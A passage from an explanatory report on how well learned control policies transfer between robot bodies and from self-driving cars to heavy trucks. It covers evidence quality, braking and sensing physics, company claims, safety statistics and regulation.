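The preprint's method may also understate transfer because it freezes the shared part of the network while the policy adapts to the target robot, whereas developers often retrain much more of a large model. Among 29 robots, pretraining on one robot improved success on another by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The method can detect transfer, because in a separate test with three arms, pretraining helped by 12.1 points when the source and target arms were the same and by 5.4 when they differed. But the source policy had already been trained on the target's exact task, which may account for some of that advantage.

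Like the preprint, Data Analogies found that a greater variety of arms and grippers hardly helped when budgets were small. Ai and colleagues are more optimistic about large collections. They argue that developers should increase the number of bodies along with the number of tasks and environments, and note that existing datasets contain only about a hundred bodies. They accept that measuring how far the gains extend will require experiments that vary all three systematically.

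Choosing a source robot for its similarity to the target doesn't remove the need for a test. The preprint used 13 features, such as mass, payload and number of joints, to predict how much a robot would gain from pretraining on the others. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the actual gains, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Predictions based only on whether the robot was an arm did better, at 0.83. Arms did worst without pretraining, so they had the most to gain, and among arms the features predicted very little. Abe and colleagues did find that four-legged robots benefited from one another's data, so similarity may matter in some settings.

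### How strong the published evidence is

He and Xu took the main transfer claim in each of 185 papers and graded it from E0 to E4 by how well the paper's comparison isolates what transferred. They classed 31 of the claims as mainly about transfer between robot bodies.

| Grade | Evidence for the claim | All 185 claims | 31 claims about bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A demonstration with no comparison | 1 | 0 |
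| E1 | A comparison with results from elsewhere | 3 | 0 |
| E2 | The researchers' own comparison, with more than one thing changed | 36 | 4 |
| E3 | A comparison that changes only what transferred, with the same target budget | 130 | 26 |
| E4 | The same as E3, with the number of trials or training runs and a measure of dispersion | 15 | 1 |

Dispersion is how much results vary, and a paper can report it as a confidence interval or a standard deviation. Of the claims, 78.4% reached E3 or E4, but only 8.1% reached E4. Most of these researchers therefore made a suitable comparison, but few reported enough for a reader to judge whether the difference could be due to chance. Some may have repeated their experiments without reporting the variation.

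He and Xu selected the papers themselves, and one person did the main grading, so the percentages don't describe the whole field. The grades also don't measure how useful a result is. A buyer can learn more from an E3 test on a real robot than from an E4 test in simulation. The grades require equal budgets only for the target robot, so a study could reach E3 without showing whether variety or volume produced its gain.

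Independent replication would give more confidence, but He and Xu found none for the 185 claims in the literature they had collected up to July 2026. They looked for cases in which a group sharing no authors with the original study had repeated its comparison under closely similar conditions.

Even published error bars can mislead if researchers count the same evidence more than once. *Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself*, from the same research programme as the July preprint, gives an example with 12 pairs of robots and three training runs for each pair. An analysis that treated the 36 runs as independent found a clear correlation between how much two robots' bodies differed and how much pretraining helped. When the researchers averaged the three runs for each pair, the confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.31 to +0.82, so there was no longer evidence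 of a relationship.

### What a test report should contain

*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a report card for tests on a new robot. The table combines that report card with recommendations from Ai and colleagues and from He and Xu.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Robots | The bodies, sensors and controllers of the source and target robots, and how they differ |
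| Novelty | Whether the robot, the task or only the combination is new, and whether the target needs a different strategy |
| Information about the body | Any description or recordings of the target that the policy receives during the test |
| Reuse and changes | Which skills, data or parts of the model carry over, and which parts the engineers retrain or replace |
| Target data | All demonstrations and practice trials on the target, including recoveries from mistakes |
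| Baseline | Performance with the same target budget but without the other robots' data |
| Setup | Calibration, camera positions, gripper and command rate |
| Work on the robot | Hours of robot time, resets and repeated runs |
| Safety | The number of emergency stops, unsafe contacts, human interventions and recoveries |
| Results | Tasks, success criteria, number of trials and dispersion |
| Earlier skills | Whether the policy can still do what it could before adaptation |
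| Failures | The cause of each failure |

Domae and colleagues stress that the final trials must be separate from any the engineers used to adjust the system. Otherwise, the success rate partly reflects how well the engineers fitted the policy to the test. Domae and colleagues also suggest plotting performance against one measure of the work done on the target robot, such as demonstrations or human interventions. Such a plot would show the difference between a system that reached 80% success after five demonstrations and one that needed five hundred.

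Ai and colleagues sort the causes of failure into perception and understanding, data and interfaces, the match between the robots' bodies, and physical execution. If a policy picks the right object but chooses a point the arm can't reach, the problem is the match between bodies. If it chooses a suitable grasp and the object slips, the problem is execution. More varied camera images would fix neither problem. They recommend varying one property of the robot at a time in simulation, which can show which difference makes a policy fail.

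The safety row is the one published papers most often leave blank. Domae and colleagues tried to fill in their card for nine groups of well-known methods but found no counts of safety stops, interventions and recoveries for seven of them. Without those counts, a robot that succeeded in 90 of 100 trials because someone kept stopping it just before a collision looks the same as one that needed no help.

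## Moving a driving system between cars and heavy trucks

Self-driving companies make some of the boldest claims about transferring skills between machines, and their vehicles can do far more harm than a robot arm. A loaded American tractor-trailer can weigh up to 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes), about 18 times as much as a 2-tonne car. A few companies have run the same driving system on both cars and heavy trucks, or plan to, and their experience gives some idea of which parts of driving depend on the vehicle.

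### What carries over from cars

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, began a truck programme in 2017 after nearly a decade of work on cars. It kept the same core algorithms and fine-tuned them for trucks and freeways. Waymo said its work on cars had solved many of the core problems, but that trucks needed more time to respond and were harder to manoeuvre (Babcock, 2020, *Waymo*).

| Part of driving | What carries over from a car | What a truck changes |
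|---|---|---|
| Recognizing road users | What cars, cyclists and pedestrians look like | The distance at which the system has to recognize them, and the height of the cameras |
| Predicting traffic | How people usually drive and walk | How other drivers behave around a long vehicle that accelerates slowly |
| Road rules | Signs, signals and right of way | Truck speed limits, lane bans, weight limits and low bridges |
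| Braking | When a vehicle ought to stop | How early it has to start, which also depends on the load |
| Turning | Which lane to end up in | The path, because the trailer cuts the corner |
| Seeing nearby objects | What to look for | The blind spots |

In a turn, a trailer cuts well inside the path of the tractor (the front part of the truck, with the engine and cab). If the coupling between them follows a circle of radius $R$, and the trailer's axles are a distance $L$ behind it, the axles settle onto a circle of radius $\sqrt{R^2-L^2}$ once the turn has lasted long enough. With $R$ = 15 m and $L$ = 12 m, that circle has a radius of 9 m, so the trailer's wheels run 6 m inside the coupling's path. On a car whose axles are 3 m apart, the rear wheels run about 30 cm inside the path of the front ones in a turn of the same radius.

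At an ordinary street corner, the trailer doesn't have time to settle completely into the turn, but a path that suits a car could still take the trailer over the kerb, where people may be standing. The truck has to swing wide first, so a driving system that learned on cars needs a different way of reaching the same lane.

A heavy truck's blind spots call for different hardware from a car's. For *TruckDrive*, Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues (2026) used a truck with 37 sensors to record data for training and testing driving systems. They arranged the sensors to cover the areas directly in front of the cab, behind the trailer and along its sides. Waymo's cars had a single roof dome containing lidar, which measures distance with laser light. On a truck, the trailer blocked part of that dome's view, so Waymo fitted two domes.

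A truck can also change between trips. The same tractor may pull a full trailer in the morning and an empty one in the afternoon, cutting the total weight by more than half. A policy could infer the load from how the truck responds, as the drone policies did, but it is safer to weigh the truck before it leaves so that the policy has the correct load before any emergency stop.

### Braking at a distance that suits a car

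At 65 mph (29 metres a second), an 80,000-pound truck has about 15 megajoules (MJ) of kinetic energy ($\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$), and a 2-tonne car has 0.84 MJ. The truck would need 18 times the car's braking force to stop in the same distance, but trucks usually need a longer distance. *Why Camera-Only Autonomy Hits a Wall for Trucks* (Daly, 2025) gives an emergency stopping distance of roughly 100 m for a car at 70 mph and 200 m for a fully loaded truck at highway speed.

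Suppose that engineers move a driving system from a car to a truck without changing when it brakes, and that it starts braking 100 m from a stationary obstacle. Under constant deceleration, a vehicle that needs a distance $D$ to stop from a speed $v_0$ has slowed to

$$v = v_0\sqrt{1 - \frac{d}{D}}$$

after braking for a distance $d$. With $d$ at 100 m and $D$ at 200 m, the truck reaches the obstacle at 71% of its original speed, or 46 mph, with half its energy. The remaining 7.7 MJ is about nine times the energy the car had before it started braking.

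Daly co-founded PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks with long-range sensors, so these distances are worth checking. Other developers give similar ones. *Why Autonomous Trucks Are Harder Than Everyone Expected* (George, 2024) reports that Chris Urmson, who runs the self-driving truck company Aurora, spoke of 150 to 200 m on a freeway. Ghilotti and colleagues say a fully loaded truck needs more than 150–200 m at 120 km/h (75 mph). But Aurora also builds long-range sensors, and Ghilotti and colleagues work for Torc Robotics, another self-driving truck developer.

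US federal brake standards suggest that a truck in good condition can stop in less than Daly's 200 m. Most new tractors must stop from 60 mph within 250 feet (76 m) on a dry, high-grip surface when loaded and pulling a test trailer without brakes. At the same deceleration, a stop from 65 mph takes about 90 m, or nearly 120 m if one second passes before the brakes take effect. The federal limit for cars, 70 m from 62 mph, is not much shorter, although most cars stop well within it. Daly's figure is better understood as a cautious planning distance that allows for rain, worn brakes or a downhill slope.

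Even with the shorter figure, braking at a car's distance would be dangerous. If a truck that only just meets the standard starts responding 100 m from the obstacle, and its brakes take effect one second later, it hits the obstacle at about 30 mph. At that speed, the truck has nearly four times the kinetic energy of the car at full speed.

Correcting the braking point is fairly easy, because engineers can measure the truck's braking performance and enter it into the planning software. But the truck can brake earlier only if its sensors detect the obstacle in time.

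### Detecting an obstacle 200 m away

At 65 mph, a truck covers 100 m in 3.4 seconds and 200 m in 6.9 seconds. Most public datasets for self-driving come from cities, and their labels typically extend only 70 to 100 m from the vehicle. Ghilotti and colleagues tested leading driving models designed for such data on their own highway recordings. Beyond 150 m, performance on three-dimensional perception tasks, such as locating other vehicles, fell by 31% to 99%. A system that reliably recognizes a stopped car in a city may therefore miss the same car at the distance a truck needs.

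Longer range also takes more computing. Many models divide the surroundings into a grid seen from above, so doubling the range in every direction quadruples the number of squares.

Distance is a particular problem for cameras. Two cameras a distance $B$ apart see the same object at slightly different positions in their images. If the shift between those positions is $\delta$ pixels and the focal length of the lenses, also in pixels, is $f$, the object's distance is $Z = fB/\delta$. A small error $\Delta\delta$ in measuring the shift then causes a distance error of about

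$$\Delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{fB}\,\Delta\delta$$

A camera system's error in estimating distance grows with the square of the distance. In Daly's example, a camera system accurate to within 8 m at a range of 100 m would be accurate only to within 32 m at 200 m. A car stopped 200 m ahead might appear to be anywhere from 168 m to 232 m away.

The error also depends on $fB$, so 32 m is not a physical limit. Placing the cameras twice as far apart and doubling the focal length would bring it back down to 8 m. An article in the trade magazine Supply & Demand Chain Executive, *Why Autonomous Trucking is Most Important Application of Physical AI*, says that a one-pixel error can mean an error of 30 yards at a range of about 550 yards. By the same square law, that is only about 4 m at 200 m, so Daly seems to have had a much less precise camera system in mind. Longer lenses each see a narrower part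 of the road, though, so the truck needs more cameras.

A neural network can also judge distance with one camera, from how large a familiar object appears. The error still grows with the square of the distance, but it depends on the object's width instead of the distance between the cameras. The network can also misjudge the width. Daly points out that a toy car close to the lens can look like a real one further away.

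Lidar measures distance by timing how long light takes to return from an object. According to Daly, its error is a few centimetres at 100 m and only a few more at 200 m. But the gaps between its measurements widen with distance. Each long-range lidar on the TruckDrive truck scans about 100 lines over a vertical angle of 30 degrees. If the lines are evenly spaced, they are about 1 m apart at 200 m and 2 m apart at 400 m, so a tyre in the road could fall between two of them.

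### Cameras alone or cameras with lidar

Tesla wants its vehicles to drive with cameras alone. Andrej Karpathy, then its senior director of AI, explained why at a 2019 event described in Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. He argued that people drive using their eyes and a biological neural network, and that road signs and traffic lights are made to be seen. In this view, lidar is a shortcut that lets developers put off solving vision. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was still making the comparison with human drivers in early 2025, according to Contrary Research.

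Tesla's other reasons are cost and data. In 2019, by Miller's estimates, sensors and computers could add more than 100,000 dollars to the cost of a Waymo car, while Tesla's approach added perhaps 2,000. Cheaper equipment meant more cars on the road, which meant more training data. Tesla had over a billion miles from cars with its Autopilot driver-assistance system, while Waymo had about 10 million miles of automated driving.

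The best argument for cameras on trucks, as on cars, is that people already drive by eyesight, and human truck drivers stop 80,000-pound vehicles this way. They rarely need to know an exact distance, because when they see something in the lane ahead, they can slow down gently and work out what it is as they get closer. A camera system could do the same if it notices the object.

The other two reasons are weaker for trucks. A truck costs several times as much as a car and is in use more of the time, so its owner can more easily justify expensive sensors. Tesla's data also comes overwhelmingly from cars, which have lower cameras, shorter stopping distances and usually no trailer.

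Aurora and PlusAI combine cameras with lidar and radar. Lockridge (2026), in *Tesla Wants a Self-Driving Semi. Are Cameras Enough?*, reports that Aurora's lidar can detect objects more than 1,000 m ahead, which gives the truck over 34 seconds to respond. That time is correct for a truck travelling at 65 mph, but detecting an object that far away doesn't mean the system can identify it. Urmson's main reason for using several types of sensor is that conditions such as rain and dust affect each type differently.

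Daly also argues that engineers can check a lidar's distance measurements directly, but nobody can prove that a neural network will judge distance correctly in every situation. Tesla would need an enormous number of miles to build the same confidence. PlusAI has also tried driving with the lidar turned off, and Daly says the system's perception broke down at long range, but gives no figures.

Cameras also have trouble with glare and darkness. In 2016 and 2019, Tesla cars on Autopilot crashed into the sides of white trailers crossing the road, killing their drivers. Miller attributes both crashes to a failure to detect a white trailer against a bright sky. Camera-only systems have improved a lot since then. By September 2026, Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was carrying passengers in Austin.

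Electrek's *Musk says Tesla Semi self-driving is a year away* (2026) reports that Tesla had logged 380,000 miles without supervision after a year of testing, in a restricted area with lower speeds. Urmson told an interviewer that a car moving at 15 mph can stop within about 15 feet. Tesla's record is good evidence that cameras can be enough for some driving, but not that they are enough for a truck on a highway.

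### The state of Tesla's self-driving truck

Tesla's electric truck, the Semi, doesn't yet drive itself. Tesla first showed it in 2017, with driver assistance, and demonstrated trucks following one another automatically. Musk discussed a self-driving version with investors on 22 July 2026, but reports differ on the schedule. Electrek quotes him as expecting it to work around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Transport Topics' *Tesla to turn self-driving focus to trucks in 2027 at latest* (2026) gives those dates for the start of more intensive development, and quotes a promise that it will "definitely be working next year".

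In both accounts, cars would have priority for the next six months. According to EVwire, Musk did not want the Semi to distract from work on the high-volume Model 3 and Model Y. This suggests that Tesla doesn't expect the car system to work on a truck without substantial extra effort. Lockridge mentions Semi prototypes with roof-mounted equipment for checking the cameras' output against other measurements, so Tesla is at least collecting data from the truck itself.

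PepsiCo received a handful of Tesla Semis at the end of 2022. *Tesla begins delivering Semi trucks to customers after years of delays* (Revell, 2026) reports that deliveries from Tesla's high-volume production line in Nevada began in September 2026. That month, Musk said that Tesla would add self-driving to the Semi "in the near future", according to *埃隆·马斯克谈特斯拉Semi全自动驾驶*, a post by the Chinese car blogger 车评人小杜 (2026). Musk described drivers switching it on during long journeys and arriving refreshed. A system with a driver in the cab would be useful, but it is a much smaller step than a truck with nobody aboard. Tesla may also take longer than Musk suggests, because by Electrek's count it has missed every self-driving deadline that has come due since 2013.

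### Waabi's two claims

The Toronto company Waabi makes the strongest claim about moving a driving system to a new truck. Waabi (2026) announced in June that its system, trained to drive a Peterbilt 579, had transferred zero-shot to a Volvo VNL Autonomous, with no new real-world or simulation data and no fine-tuning. The two trucks differ in their sensors, control systems and physical characteristics. According to Waabi, the Volvo drove on highways and complex city streets without human intervention from the first mile.

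If the account is accurate, the result is impressive, because changing only the controller was enough to make policies fail on the WidowX arm. But the Peterbilt and the Volvo are both heavy tractors that pull similar trailers, so their stopping distances, turning paths and blind spots are probably much alike. The announcement also gives no performance figures, including how many miles the Volvo drove or how the Peterbilt performed on the same roads. On He and Xu's scale, the result would count as E0, a demonstration with no comparison.

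The announcement also leaves unclear how much work came before the first mile. A caption says the transfer required no engineering, but the text describes Waabi and Volvo working together to integrate the system. *Waabi raises up to $1 billion and partners with Uber* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by January 2026, Volvo trucks with Waabi's software were already driving in Texas with safety drivers.

In the same article, Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, also makes the wider claim that one model will drive both trucks and robotaxis. She told Kahn that the model "will be aware which vehicle it's driving". Waabi plans to put at least 25,000 robotaxis on Uber's network. Axios' *Self-driving truck company Waabi raises $1B to expand into robotaxis* explains that the plan grew out of teaching the trucks to use city streets so that they could deliver to a customer's door. At the time, it was unclear which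 car Waabi would use, or where and when the service would start.

In terms of stopping distance, moving a driving system from a truck to a car is safer than the reverse. A system that brakes early enough for a truck would stop a car with room to spare, though needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. The change of surroundings is probably harder to handle, because a robotaxi spends much more time among pedestrians and cyclists and has to pick up passengers at the kerb.

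Waabi's results since then have been for trucks. In September 2026, its chief operating officer, Lior Ron, said the system was ready for use in Texas as soon as Volvo finished validating the truck, which he expected by the end of the year (Riehl, *Waabi COO says company’s autonomous trucks are ready for deployment*, 2026). In October, the trucks began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston for Warp, according to WBAP's *Volvo, Waabi Launch Autonomous Freight Runs From Dallas To Houston* (2026). Evertiq's *Volvo krokar arm med Waabi och levererar styckegods med autonoma lastbilar* (2026) identifies the vehicle as the Volvo VNL Autonomous, the target of the June transfer.

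By 2 December, Waabi's trucks were also delivering materials to a data-centre site in West Texas. Cole (2026), in *Waabi’s autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data centres in Texas*, gives no figures for safety or human intervention and doesn't say whether anyone was in the cab. The deliveries are evidence that the system can do commercial work on the Volvo, but not that it can drive a car.

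### What changing vehicles cost Waymo and Aurora

Waymo had a good starting point for trucks, with 20 million miles of automated driving on public roads and 15 billion in simulation. It still had to add sensors, fine-tune its software and hire veteran truck drivers to advise the engineers and drive the test trucks. It also found that nobody sold a truck with backup braking and steering systems, which passenger cars already had. Without them, a single fault could leave a driverless truck unable to stop or steer, so Waymo had to develop suitable trucks with manufacturers and their suppliers.

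In 2023, Waymo set trucks aside to focus on ride-hailing. This was a business decision, not evidence that the driving system had failed on trucks. But Waymo would have had less reason to choose between the two businesses if the car system had needed little extra work to drive a truck. Road conditions can be as big an obstacle as the vehicle. In November 2026, Waymo took even its cars off US freeways for a time after California banned them there, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

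Aurora chose trucks before robotaxis, although Urmson had been chief technology officer at Waymo and its other founders had worked on cars at Tesla and Uber. In the interview that George reports, Urmson said that several companies had turned to trucks because freeways looked easier than cities, but had underestimated trucks' stopping distance and energy. Aurora had to invest in its own long-range lidar. By March 2026, its trucks had driven more than 250,000 miles on Texas highways with nobody in the cab, so a company can overcome these problems if it designs for trucks.

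Waymo and Aurora both intended to use one driving system in several kinds of vehicle, but each ended up prioritizing one kind. Money and demand also influenced those choices, so their histories don't show exactly how hard it is to switch vehicles. They do suggest that much of the difficulty lies outside the driving model. FreightWaves' *The real barrier to driverless trucks is no longer software* describes research by the firm Telemetry that reaches a similar conclusion, naming manufacturing and support networks as the main obstacles. PlusAI's chief executive, who joined the discussion of that research, benefits if the software seems ready, but Waabi's experience also supports the conclusion. Waabi says its model needed no new data to drive the Volvo, but the company still had to wait for Volvo to validate the truck.

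## Deciding how much evidence is needed when failures cost more

Even if Waabi had published a success rate for the Volvo, that number alone couldn't tell anyone whether the truck was ready, because it leaves out what each failure costs. If a machine fails with probability $p$ and an average failure costs $c$, the expected harm per use is

$$H = p \times c$$

π0.7 failed to fold about one shirt in five with the UR5e arms. If a worker then spends 20 cents' worth of time refolding the shirt, the expected harm is 4 cents per shirt. Human drivers fail far less often. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, cite an estimate of 382 crashes per 100 million miles in the United States, including those nobody reports. Drivers therefore complete 99.9996% of their miles without a crash. But crashes cost the country more than 800 billion dollars a year,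 or very roughly 70,000 dollars each, so the expected harm is about 27 cents a mile. A car that failed as often as the folding robot, crashing once every five miles, would do 14,000 dollars of damage per mile.

When a policy moves to a machine whose failures do ten times as much harm, it has to fail a tenth as often to keep the expected harm the same. Even that may be too lenient, because the average treats one typical crash as equivalent to 350,000 badly folded shirts. Many people would want a stricter limit when the harm is permanent or falls on someone who never agreed to the risk.

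### What a run without failures can prove

A buyer rarely knows $p$ and has to estimate it from tests. Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. The probability of such a run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

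When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Many of the robot tests described earlier had 20 trials per policy. For 20 successes out of 20, the rule gives an upper bound of 15% on the failure rate, and the exact figure is 13.9%. A robot with a perfect score could still fail about one time in seven. A single failure in the 20 trials raises the bound to 22%. Showing that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 150 hours at three minutes each.

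Combining the two formulas gives an upper bound on the expected harm of about $3c/n$, so the number of clean trials has to grow in proportion to the cost of a failure. If 20 trials are enough when a failure costs 20 cents, a job where a failure costs 2,000 dollars needs 200,000 trials for the same assurance. Few buyers could run that many, but they can often reduce $c$ instead by fencing off the robot, slowing it down or giving it lighter things to carry.

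The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the work the robot will do. Twenty attempts with the same cup on the same table give very little evidence about how the robot will handle other cups, and no formula can correct for that.

### Why test driving takes so long

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The US rate was slightly lower in the first half of 2026, at 1.02, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, an announcement from the US road safety agency, NHTSA. Showing that a self-driving car matches that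 rate would take about 294 million miles, because a lower death rate takes more miles to demonstrate.

A car with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Estimating the death rate takes even longer than putting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the 2013 rate, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

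Testing for more frequent events takes much less driving. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't show that a car is safe before its release, and that developers also need other methods.

### Waymo's record

At the time of that report, Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. But it drove most of them while running a taxi service, so much of the evidence came after the decision to let the cars operate.

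According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or roughly 180 crashes instead of 1,020. They had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, instead of 58. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The comparison adjusts for which parts of each city the cars drove in, and the figure for all injuries also adjusts for human crashes that are never reported to the police.

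The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones. Including them is sensible when measuring how robotaxis affect a city's roads, but a freight company that employs experienced professionals should expect more from a self-driving truck.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. Austin was the only one of the four cities studied where Waymo crashed more often than people. Waymo's own figures, which count injury crashes and include later driving, show an 84% reduction there. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, according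 to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash.

Even Waymo's record is too short to support a conclusion about deaths, as the company acknowledges. At the current national rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in about 2.8 deaths. An average driver would have a 6% chance of covering that distance without a death, so even a record with no deaths would narrowly miss the 95% standard. Waymo's total also combines several versions of its software and hardware, and the latest version has driven only some of those miles.

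### The same cars on a freeway

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles. The 82% reduction can't be assumed to hold on freeways, because by Waymo's breakdown, more than 60% of the injury crashes its cars avoided would have happened at intersections or involved pedestrians or cyclists. Freeways have few of these.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes Waymo cars repeatedly entering work zones, and a video of one trying to get past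 police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

The company already knew about the hazard. In June, it had recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because a software fault could make them drive into a closed freeway construction zone, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

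The cars had the same body and driving system that had performed excellently in cities, and only the conditions were new. The incident also shows a problem with treating a fleet's miles as independent trials. Three human drivers might make three different decisions at a closure, but cars running the same software can all make the same mistake. A fault that the fleet rarely encounters can therefore stay hidden for millions of miles, then appear in many cars at once.

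The DMV was right to act on the incursions without waiting for a serious crash, because near misses happen far more often and give an earlier warning.

 

One argument against the ban is that some passengers will switch to human drivers, who also crash on freeways. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. But that argument depends on the cars already being safer, and nobody had enough freeway miles to know whether they were. The DMV also let the city service continue, because the evidence there was strong.

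More freeway driving would be a slow way to show that Waymo has fixed the problem. If a car met a closure once every 5,000 miles (an invented figure), it would need 1.5 million miles to meet 300. Waymo could stage 300 closures on a test track much sooner, and 300 successes in a row would put the failure rate below about 1% per closure. The staged closures would have to be as varied and confusing as real ones, with missing cones and contradictory signs.

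### Counting car miles towards a truck

A company that moves its driving system from cars to trucks doesn't start from nothing, but its car miles are worth less than truck miles. One way to allow for this is to multiply the car miles by a discount $a$ between 0 and 1. If neither vehicle has had a failure, the upper bound on the truck's failure rate becomes

$$\frac{3}{n_{\text{truck}} + a\,n_{\text{car}}}$$

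Bayesian statistics, which combines a prior belief with new data, gives the same formula if we start by treating every failure rate as equally plausible and count each car mile as a fraction $a$ of a truck mile.

Suppose a company wants to show that its truck has fewer than 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles. With truck data alone, it needs 30 million miles without a serious crash. Its cars have driven 200 million miles without one. If each car mile counts as a tenth of a truck mile, the car data is worth 20 million truck miles, and the truck has to drive only 10 million. If each counts as a hundredth, the car data is worth 2 million, and the truck has to drive 28 million.

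If the cars had five serious crashes in those 200 million miles, those crashes also count at one tenth, or half a crash. The truck then needs about 19 million miles without a serious crash, instead of 10 million.

The choice of discount therefore matters more than most of the driving. The formula also has a serious flaw, because 300 million clean car miles, counted at one tenth, would meet the company's target before the truck had driven at all. More car miles make the car's failure rate more certain, but they don't show how far the truck's rate differs from it. A simple safeguard is to cap the car evidence at the truck's own miles. The company would then need at least 15 million truck miles, however far its cars had driven.

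The best evidence for using one tenth would be a comparison of both vehicles on events that happen often, such as hard braking or a safety driver taking over, sorted by cause. If the truck misjudges cyclists about as often as the car does on similar roads, the car's record with cyclists should count for a lot. Engineers should give almost no weight to the car's braking record, but they can measure the truck's braking directly on a track. A company that had already moved its system to several vehicles could also check how well the old record predicted the new one each time. The company should choose the discount before seeing the truck's results, because afterward it will be tempted to pick a value that lets the truck pass.

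Conservative Bayesian inference avoids choosing a discount. The assessors state only what they are prepared to defend, and the calculation then assumes the least favourable prior belief consistent with it. For example, they might use the car record and engineering tests to say they are 80% sure that the truck has at most 1 serious crash per 100 million miles. The least favourable assumption about the other 20% is that the rate is just above the limit of 10, because a truck that barely misses the limit is the hardest kind to catch. If $\theta$ is the initial confidence, $\epsilon$ the rate the assessors believe in and $b$ the limit, then after $n$ clean miles the confidence that the truck is within the limit is at least

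$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-bn}}$$

The truck needs about 17 million clean miles to reach 95% confidence if the assessors start at 80%, about 8 million if they start at 90%, and about 33 million if they start at 50%. The method still relies on judgement, but it makes the assessors state their starting confidence openly, where others can challenge it. The company selling the truck benefits from a high starting figure, so it shouldn't be the only one to choose it.

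### How regulators treat a change of machine

Pilots have long transferred their skills from one machine to another. A US pilot can fly many small propeller planes with the same basic licence. To command a jet, or any aeroplane weighing more than 12,500 pounds (5.7 tonnes) at take-off, the pilot needs a type rating, which is a qualification for that type of aircraft. Hours on other aircraft count as experience, but the pilot must still pass a test in the new aircraft or a simulator of it.

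The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires differences training for pilots who switch between variants of one aircraft type. It grades this training from A to E according to how much has changed. At level A, pilots can just read about the changes. Level E requires training in a full simulator or the aircraft itself, and usually means a separate type rating.

This system depends on someone judging the differences correctly. Pilots of the older Boeing 737 could at first qualify for the 737 MAX with a short computer course. The course didn't mention new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. That software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA then required simulator training. As with the WidowX arm, the important change was in the control software, where it was easy to overlook.

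A short test works for pilots partly because examiners know a lot about how people learn. Someone who handles an engine failure well in a simulator will probably cope with a slightly different one in the air. Nobody has comparable experience with models that drive cars, which is a good reason to test them over more miles.

California had excluded driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) until it adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* and a summary by a law firm, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), give these minimum distances:

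| Stage | Light vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver aboard | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Adding a model, road type or area to an existing permit | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

At each of the first two stages, up to 400,000 of a truck's miles can come from other states if the company reports them in full and the conditions were comparable. The tenfold difference between trucks and cars fits the $3c/n$ formula if a truck's failures do about ten times as much harm, which is plausible given the energy involved.

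The distances are still far too short to establish safety by themselves. A million miles without a death puts the upper bound at 300 deaths per 100 million miles, about 300 times the current US rate. Such a test can catch a badly flawed system, but not one that is only several times worse than a human driver. California therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe, which the DMV and outside experts can examine.

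The rules give some credit for an earlier approval, requiring only a quarter of the original million miles for a new truck model. If Waabi held a California permit for its Peterbilt, adding the Volvo would take another 250,000 miles, even if its driving model did transfer zero-shot. Extending a truck's operating hours also takes 250,000 miles. The FAA's graded system matches the evidence more closely to the size of the change, but a change can be graded wrongly.

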